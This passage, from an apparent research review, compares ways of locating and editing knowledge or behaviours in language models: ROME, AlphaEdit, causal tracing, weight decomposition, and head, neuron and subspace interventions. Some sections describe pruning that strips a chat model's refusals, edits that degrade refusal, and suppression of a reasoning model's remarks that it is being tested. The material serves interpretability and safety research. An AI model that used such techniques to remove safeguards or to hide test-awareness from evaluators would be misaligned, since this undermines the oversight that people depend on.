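2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

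Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats such a block as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons form a vector k, called the key, and the output matrix W turns it into a value, Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* and otherwise changes the block's outputs as little as possible. The solution is

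Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*].

- The key k\* is the average of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" across several short texts.
- The value v\* comes from an optimization that makes "Paris" likely. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the same kind of thing.
- The difference v\* − Wk\* is the direction in which the edit writes.
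- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that other keys use heavily, as the inverse covariance matrix does in LEACE.
- The denominator scales the change so that Ŵk\* is exactly v\*.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction and writes a single direction. ROME is therefore a subspace edit inside a single component. Multiplying it by the key k of some other fact shows how much that fact's value changes:

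(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction equals 1 for the edited fact. Ideally, it would also be 1 for every other way of referring to the Space Needle and 0 for everything else.

When ROME makes a single edit, it works well on the edited statement itself, raising GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 22.2% to 99.8% on a set of 10,000 question-answering facts.

### Protecting other facts through thousands of edits

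Small side effects accumulate when a developer makes many edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by confining each update to directions that preserved facts don't use. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and found the directions along which these keys have almost no extent. If the columns of Û are those directions, then P = ÛÛᵀ projects onto the space they span. AlphaEdit replaces an update Δ with ΔP, and since PK₀ is close to zero,

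(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀.

The values of the preserved facts stay almost the same however large the update is. The method then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

The first term makes the new facts' keys K₁ return their new values V₁. The second protects the keys Kₚ of facts edited earlier, and the third keeps the update small.

A layer with two neurons illustrates the constraint. Suppose the edited fact has the key (0.8, 0.6), and the preserved facts use only the first neuron, so their keys point along (1, 0). Another fact, with the key (0.6, 0.8), is missing from the sample. The table gives the change in each fact's value as a share of the intended change. The ROME figures use a diagonal C with entries 9 and 1, and the AlphaEdit figures omit the penalty on the update's size.

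| Update | Edited fact | Preserved fact | Fact missing from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (C is the identity) | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| ROME | 100% | 21% | 124% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% | 133% |

In this example, AlphaEdit is the limit of ROME's correction as the entry of 9 grows without bound. The edit leaves the preserved fact unchanged, but it has to be made entirely through the second neuron, which does more damage to the fact missing from the sample. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, a missing fact's key would usually overlap much less with the edited one, but AlphaEdit's guarantee still covers only the facts in the sample.

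Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of edits that replace true facts with false ones. In the next table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more likely than the true one. Specificity is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more likely. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers.

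| Method | Efficacy | Efficacy on paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

All three scores compare two answers, so a model that produced random output would get about 50% on each. After 2,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model's scores were near 50%. AlphaEdit did much better, and the edited model's scores on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. But specificity fell by more than 21 points, so many edits also affected similar subjects.

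Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 46% and 52% on efficacy, paraphrase and specificity, about what random output would give. By 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama 3 8B, but it had not recovered in the other two models. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. An evaluation error seems plausible, because more edits of the same kind wouldn't normally repair a damaged model.

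General abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that merely sound dangerous, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Editing facts therefore damaged refusal, which a sample of Wikipedia facts does little to protect. Anand found that 1,000 edits made by fine-tuning did comparable damage to a model's use of evidence.

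Even at 2,000 edits, the models produced incoherent text, although their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to an error in the text-generation code, but the text was still incoherent after they replaced that code. They could not determine whether another error or the editing caused the rest. An editing method can evidently score well on comparisons between two answers even when the edited model fails to write usable sentences.

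How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. It worked in Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84% to 80%. In Gemma 2 2B, efficacy was 45%, and on a second dataset, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because the editing formula doesn't account for an extra normalization step that rescales each MLP block's output before it enters the residual stream.

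Later work tries to extend the protection. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), the projection is only approximate because it comes from a finite sample of keys, and the BetaEdit method measures how the resulting leakage accumulates. Another method, EvoEdit, updates the protected space as edits are made.

### Does locating a fact help to change it?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They then calculated how much of the variation in the edits' success could be explained by the layer they edited and how much by the strength of the tracing effect at that layer.

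| Predictor | Variation in success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, causal tracing adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

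A ceiling effect may partly explain this result. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found an equally weak relationship with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead.

Another variant of the editing task was to erase facts by making the right answer less likely, without choosing a new one. This is closer to removing a behavior. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, even though one might expect a fact's location to matter more for erasure. It helped most in an artificial task that, like causal tracing, added noise to the subject's name.

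They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 points to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 12 points to "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but layer 17 still adds 5 points to "Seattle". Testing the edited prompt can't distinguish this from removing the old information. A developer who wants to locate information and remove it therefore needs separate evidence that the component they found is a good place to intervene and that the old information is gone.

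Researchers sometimes skip the search for where to intervene. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to change moral judgments, edits the layer that a software library selects by default.

Causal tracing has still been useful at a broader level, by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found that finer localization can also help in models that have learned contradictory facts. They trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two versions that disagreed about a university or employer. They also trained a clean copy of each model on only one version. Transferring activations from the clean copy to the conflicted model could then switch its answer to that version.

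Targeting selected attention heads worked better than replacing a whole attention layer, so knowing which heads mattered helped in this setting. But the interventions were much less effective on real facts that are disputed or have changed over time. Replacing the best layer switched 21% to 67% of answers about the invented people, depending on the model, but only 14% to 43% of answers about real facts. Heads specialized for one of the two competing facts were far more common for the invented biographies, which may explain part of this gap. Artificial examples could therefore make localization look more useful than it is for knowledge learned in ordinary training.

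### Facts that survive an edit

Changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. If an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time but to dependent facts only about 50% of the time.

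Two new tests checked whether edits carried over to reversed facts and synonyms. After ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and placed Rome in Italy. After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, direct edits succeeded at least 96% of the time, but success on reversed facts and synonyms was much lower.

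The formula for ROME suggests why. The edit responds to k\*, the key for "toothache", and "tooth pain" is a different string of tokens with a different key, k. If the two keys overlap little, the fraction k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is small, and the old value comes through almost unchanged. A developer wants a small fraction for unrelated facts, but the fraction depends on how much a key overlaps with k\*, whether or not its subject is a synonym. The edit can therefore miss "tooth pain" and still spread to similar subjects, as it often did on CounterFact.

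This matters more for removal than for correction, because a single successful rephrasing is enough to recover a dangerous or private fact, while a model that usually gives the updated answer may be good enough when a fact has changed. To remove a fact, a developer would have to edit it under every name for its subject and in every direction someone could ask about it. Each of these edits would add to the kind of damage that accumulated in AlphaEdit's longer tests.

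People with access to the weights may be able to detect and reverse an edit without rephrasing prompts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how they can identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of ROME's update, and the changed relation from the edited matrix. Since ROME only adds a matrix to the weight matrix W, anyone who could estimate the added matrix could subtract it to restore the original W.

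Brief retraining on related text might also bring back the original fact if an edit only overrides it, because other layers may still supply the original information. Pham and colleagues found evidence that separate circuits can hold two competing versions of a fact in the same model, which makes this more plausible. A test of removal should therefore include retraining on related facts, as well as reversed questions and synonyms.

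### Dividing the weights themselves

Knowledge neurons and ROME both take for granted that an MLP block is a meaningful unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) of the company Goodfire instead let training decide how to divide a model's weights. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + R.

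Like ROME's update, each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. But ROME adds a new piece for one fact, while this method looks for pieces the model already uses.

A second network estimates the importance g of each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favors having few important pieces. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1, in any combination, including the most harmful combinations an optimizer can find.

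The requirement to allow any combination deals with two problems that affect simpler ablations. The first is that pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could look unimportant even though removing just one would change the answer. The second is that pieces can back each other up. In either case, the method can't label both pieces unimportant.

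Braun and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at a typical token. Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. For example, removing one piece in layer 1 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, a behavior that several heads shared, while removing any other piece of the same type hardly affected it. The head most involved in this behavior also did other things, such as attending to punctuation. Zeroing that head would have disrupted those other functions and left part of the behavior in other heads.

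Removing pieces could also be quite selective. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from its MLP blocks lowered that probability to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions toward other closing marks such as ")". Apparently, the model could no longer match the type of bracket but could still predict that one needed closing. Still, a rank-one piece isn't always specific to one concept. One piece that helped the model predict "her" after "The princess lost" responded to female names and to various other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

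It is easy to underestimate the number of pieces behind a behavior, because a small set can produce the behavior without including every piece involved. For the same sentence, six pieces were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an optimizer chose the most harmful way to weaken the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under this stricter test, Braun and colleagues needed 150 pieces, and even those did not fully capture the computation.

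They also tried editing the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They chose a piece that reads the signal for the start of an emoticon, kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one for "o". For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on either 10 or 947 examples. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon's first character, and on general text.

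| Comparison with the manual edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| LoRA, 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit required no training examples of the new behavior, so it may be most useful when examples are scarce. With enough data, ordinary training was more precise. Braun and colleagues say the editing method was the first one they tried, and they expect a better choice of writing direction to reduce the side effects.

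The decomposition is still approximate. Randomly weakening pieces classed as unimportant raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and its predictions broke down when an optimizer had 160 or more steps to find a harmful combination to weaken. Braun and colleagues also say they picked emoticons because several pieces seemed to be devoted to them. A behavior such as sycophancy, which draws on much of what a model does in conversation, may have no dedicated pieces to edit.

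## Which level is more precise in side-by-side tests?

In tests of both levels on the same model and task, learned subspaces have usually been more precise than whole attention heads or single coordinates. The difference is often small, and part of it comes from better training signals rather than from the level itself. Most of these tests also swap information between inputs instead of removing a behavior. In a study that did remove a behavior at two levels, the damage to general abilities depended mainly on whether the researchers had first excluded from removal what those abilities depend on.

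### Changing one attribute of a city

Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL, the test that used the continents and languages of cities, to compare methods on equal terms. It covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Every method edits the residual stream of Llama2-7B at the last token of the entity's name. The methods differ in which part of this 4,096-dimensional vector they replace with its value from another input. Each method receives the score

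score = ½ (cause + isolation).

The Cause score, which corresponds to efficacy, is the share of tests in which the target attribute takes the other entity's value. The Isolation score, which corresponds to specificity, is the share in which a different attribute keeps its original value. The table gives scores in percent for new prompts about familiar entities and for new entities.

| Part replaced | What guides the choice | New prompts | New entities |
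|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Nothing | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| SAE features | Attribute labels | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Selected coordinates | Results of swaps | 49.8 | 52.2 |
| Selected coordinates, multi-task | Results of swaps, with a penalty for side effects | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| DAS subspace | Results of swaps | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | Results of swaps, with a penalty for side effects | 65.6 | 60.1 |

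An edit that did nothing would score almost 50 under this formula, because it would leave every other attribute unchanged. A swap of the whole vector that transferred every attribute perfectly would also score 50. A score below 50 is therefore no evidence that a method can separate attributes. Without the penalty, selected coordinates barely score above 50.

The last four rows show that better directions and better training each contributed a substantial part of the lead. DAS and the coordinate method learn from the same swaps, but only DAS can rotate the space. On new prompts, rotation added 7.5 points without the penalty and 11.7 with it. The penalty added 4.1 points for the coordinate method and 8.3 for DAS.

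For cities with new prompts, multi-task DAS has a higher average score than ordinary DAS because it gained more specificity than it lost efficacy. It left the other attributes unchanged in 85.9% of tests, compared with 40.6% for ordinary DAS, but changed the target attribute in only 55.4%, compared with 75.3%. Someone who cares more about eliminating the target completely could reasonably prefer ordinary DAS.

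Huang and colleagues call the selected coordinates "neurons", but these are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and have no special meaning. RAVEL shows that learned directions work better than these largely arbitrary axes, but it doesn't test learned directions against real components such as attention heads.

### Attributes that no method could separate

One of the inseparable pairs in RAVEL was a city's country and language. Language usually follows from country, so a model may not need to store the two separately. Ordinary DAS changed a city's language as intended in 54.0% of tests with new prompts, but left other attributes unchanged in only 27.7%. Multi-task DAS left other attributes unchanged in 90.3% of tests, but changed the language in only 20.0%.

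The other pair, latitude and longitude, needs a different explanation because one is a poor predictor of the other. Both answers are numbers, and the model may retrieve them together as a position on the map. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the place and subspace for each intervention. It scored higher than multi-task DAS in Llama3-8B, using about 2.4 times as much computation, but still learned nearly the same subspace for latitude and longitude. The overlap is therefore less likely to be due to a weak search method, though both methods search only for linear subspaces.

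Verbs were even harder. With new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense as intended in 92.0% of tests but left the verb's other attributes unchanged in only 11.9%. Multi-task DAS left them unchanged in 88.4% but changed the past tense in only 1.2%. The model probably represents which verb it has read and derives "walked" or "walks" from that when a prompt requires it. If so, no part of this vector represents only the past tense, and an edit at either level would have to act later, where the model produces the required form.

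### Coordinates, SAE features and learned directions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to more models and tasks. The benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable in a model's activations and control it by swapping. The variables include the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, whether an addition problem requires carrying a one, and three city attributes from RAVEL. The RAVEL tests are split equally between cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same.

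The comparison between coordinates and SAE features is fairer here than in RAVEL. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained relatively small SAEs, with 16,384 features, and selected features with a linear classifier. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs published by other groups, and used a single procedure to learn which features or coordinates to swap. The table shows the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B that had the predicted result, at each method's best layer.

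| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Position of the answer, simple color questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Carrying a one | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

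DAS scored highest in every row, beating selected coordinates by 2 to 18 points. SAE features did worse than coordinates in every row, and worse than the whole vector in two. But elsewhere in the benchmark, swapping the whole vector at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B transferred the answer to a science question in 100% of tests, compared with 94% for DAS. Dividing a vector doesn't help if it holds only one thing that matters for the task.

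SAEs have the disadvantage of reconstructing activations imperfectly, whereas a rotation loses no information. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that adding the reconstruction error back often lowered scores on its version of RAVEL by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error may still contain information about the original city, which would interfere with the swap.

Another possible reason is that some SAE features largely duplicate individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines SAEs with 262,144 features, trained on the output of an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B. About 4.4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and these accounted for 19.2% of feature activity. In a second SAE trained from a different random start, 83.4% of the neuron-like features reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others. The features that reappear across training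 runs may therefore often be ones that single neurons already represent.

That can't directly explain the results in MIB, where the SAEs and the coordinates both came from the residual stream. But it supports the recommendation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) to compare every new method of this kind with ordinary MLP neurons. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell whether using an SAE is more precise than switching off neurons.

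### Nonlinear methods

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two entries from another team that have since improved on DAS in the same benchmark. One adds a small neural network to DAS during training, and the other adds only a simple function that compresses large values. In Llama 3.1 8B, both raised the best score from 64 to 78 or 79 for a city's country, and from 70 to 79 for its language. For carrying a one, the simpler entry scored 65, the same as DAS.

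Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues raised the same concern when nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models. The concern may apply less here because the simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one. The network also operates only during training, so it may just make the search more effective, with the final edit still acting on an ordinary linear subspace. Running both entries on an untrained copy of the model would help settle the question.

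### Whole heads and directions inside them

MIB's most direct comparison of the two levels uses GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had identified four heads that send later layers information about the position and identity of the repeated name, so that the model can avoid repeating it again. Mueller and colleagues tested how well one could change either piece of information without changing the other.

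They tried every way of assigning whole heads to the two variables. The best assignment used three heads for position and one for identity. They then looked for coordinates or directions inside the same four heads. To score each method, they calculated how strongly the model should prefer one name over the other after a swap and compared this with its actual preference. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

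| Part swapped | Error for position | Error for identity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected coordinates inside the heads | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DAS directions inside the heads | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Using directions within heads instead of whole heads reduced the error by 10% for position and 26% for identity. This suggests that heads carry more than one kind of information, since dividing them should otherwise have made little difference. For position, selecting coordinates achieved nearly all of the improvement, so the main benefit came from using only part of a head. Finding the right directions mattered more for identity.

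This result agrees with the evidence that heads often perform several functions, but the remaining errors are large, and it covers one task in one small model. The comparison was also made within heads that researchers had already found, so it doesn't show whether a direction in the residual stream, which combines the output of many heads, would be more precise than either method.

### Blocks, heads and single neurons

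The size of the component also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared sets of attention heads and MLP blocks with sets of single MLP neurons, using five models and six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the task's examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task.

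When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one ranking method and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks shared many MLP blocks, so removing the addition circuit, for example, largely meant removing parts needed for every task. When circuits consisted of neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing any other circuit.

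The neuron circuits had a different weakness. Most of the important neurons changed from one example to the next, so the circuits contained only about 4% of the neurons that ranked as important on a typical example. The circuits of heads and blocks contained 78% to 89% of the parts that ranked as important. Removing the shared neurons still clearly hurt performance on most tasks, but a behavior might survive on inputs that rely on other neurons. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features don't solve either problem.

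The neuron circuits also removed a much smaller fraction of the model, which could account for some of their precision. A similar issue affects another part of MIB, where sets of edges reproduced a model's behavior more closely than sets of whole heads and blocks. The benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, so a set of a given size can include far fewer whole components than edges.

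### Weights and ranks in a safety-trained model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, compared two levels by removing parts of Llama2-7B-chat. They wanted to know why small changes can undo a model's safety training, so they looked for the parts that matter most when the model declines harmful requests. At the finer level, a part was a single entry in a weight matrix, which they call a neuron. At the other level, it was a rank, a piece of a weight matrix that writes along one direction, much like those Braun and colleagues studied.

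The unedited model had an average accuracy of 0.58 on six tests of general ability. Removing the entries most important for safety lowered this to about 0.35, and removing only the top rank lowered it to 0.38. Guessing would give an average of about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. Both edits apparently destroyed nearly everything the tests measure, so the gap of 0.03 between them can't show which level is more precise.

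Wei and colleagues then excluded the parts that general ability also needs, which largely prevented the loss at both levels. Accuracy stayed above 0.5 when they removed entries and, in one case, at 0.58 when they removed ranks, although each removal severely weakened the model's safety behavior. The exclusion probably helped because declining a request also requires understanding it and writing a grammatical answer, so a search for whatever is most active during refusals also finds the parts that support those abilities.

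At the same general accuracy, removing whole attention heads consistently eliminated less of the safety behavior than removing selected entries did. The heads were chosen because their activations best distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the search didn't exclude heads needed for general ability. The result may therefore reflect the selection method more than the size of the parts.

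The main lesson is that removing an unwanted behavior requires examples of what to keep as well as what to remove. The results of multi-task DAS and of Wang and colleagues' work on false refusals agree with this. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, separating the behavior from other functions mattered far more than choosing between entries and ranks.

### Combining neurons with a protected direction

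A developer can also use the two levels together. Some reasoning models write, while working through a request, that they are probably being tested. Evaluators may want to suppress this awareness to find out whether a model would behave as safely in normal use. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried this in QwQ-32B, either by holding selected MLP neurons at an average value or by steering the residual stream away from a direction for evaluation awareness.

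On one benchmark, the neuron edit suppressed the remarks much more than steering did. Both methods also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, though refusals stayed near their usual level when only the smallest set of neurons was edited. Editing larger sets lowered refusals further but did little more to suppress the remarks, which had already almost disappeared.

Feng and colleagues then changed the neuron edit so that it left each MLP block's output along the refusal direction unchanged. The remarks stayed suppressed, and about half of the lost refusals returned. The other half may depend on different directions, or on the awareness itself. This combination of neuron and direction methods was more precise than the neuron edit alone. The experiment doesn't establish how neuron and direction edits compare in general, because the two suppressed the remarks to different degrees.

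### Restoring heads and erasing a direction

In one comparison, intervening on components worked much better than erasing a direction. In 2026, a researcher tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had deliberately fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. One repair ran the original model on the same question and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads into the fine-tuned model. The other erased a direction found by subtracting one model's average activations from the other's. A language model judged the answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had written each one.

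| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, direction erased | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Restoring heads also worked in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The researcher describes the work as exploratory and notes that it used one random seed, two narrow fine-tunes and a few dozen questions, and that no clinicians checked the verdicts.

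The head repair also gave the 17 heads the original model's response to each question, while erasing the direction supplied no new information. The head repair could change more dimensions too. If a head in this model has 128 dimensions, the 17 heads had up to 2,176 in total, while erasing one direction at all 28 layers changes only 28. The result is therefore good evidence that a correction can be made through a small share of the model's 784 heads, but weak evidence that removing heads works better than removing a direction.

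A second experiment by the same researcher suggests how much the difference between restoring and removing could matter. Setting nine heads and three groups of MLP neurons to zero reduced sycophantic answers only from 97% to 78%, and scores on science questions fell by three points. The two experiments targeted different behaviors, so their results are not directly comparable.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

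None of these studies compares interventions on heads or neurons with interventions on a subspace under equal conditions for removing the same behavior. At least four differences in the test conditions can favor one level regardless of its precision.

- **Supervision.** DAS trains on the task itself, but an SAE does not. In SAEBench, the supervised comparison method trained for 10 passes over the data instead of the usual 2. A fair test would give every method the same examples and the same penalty for side effects.
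- **Number of dimensions.** A larger edit can remove more and damage more. In RAVEL, most attributes scored best when DAS used 512 or 2,048 dimensions, which is an eighth or half of the whole vector. A single neuron or a single direction is a much smaller edit than that.
- **Number of sites.** Researchers often erase a direction at every layer but zero a head in only one, which gives later layers more opportunity to compensate.
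- **Swapping or deleting.** RAVEL and the tests of variables in MIB replace one value with another, and success at this doesn't guarantee success at removal.

A better approach than making the edits exactly the same size is to increase the strength of each until both remove the same share of the behavior on new inputs. Requiring equal size isn't always sensible, because part of a direction's appeal is that it can remove a behavior with one dimension. Each level would also need its own random control.

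Which level is more precise could also depend on how much of the behavior must be removed. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy, for instance, might measure damage by how much less often the model agrees with true statements.

| Share of sycophancy removed | Damage from removing heads | Damage from erasing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 90% | 8 points | 4 points |

In this invented example, two fairly specialized heads might be enough to remove half the behavior, but removing 90% requires intervening on many more heads that also serve other functions. Intervening on the direction causes some damage from the start because it overlaps with ordinary agreement, but that damage grows more slowly. A test at only one strength would not show that the more precise method changes with strength.
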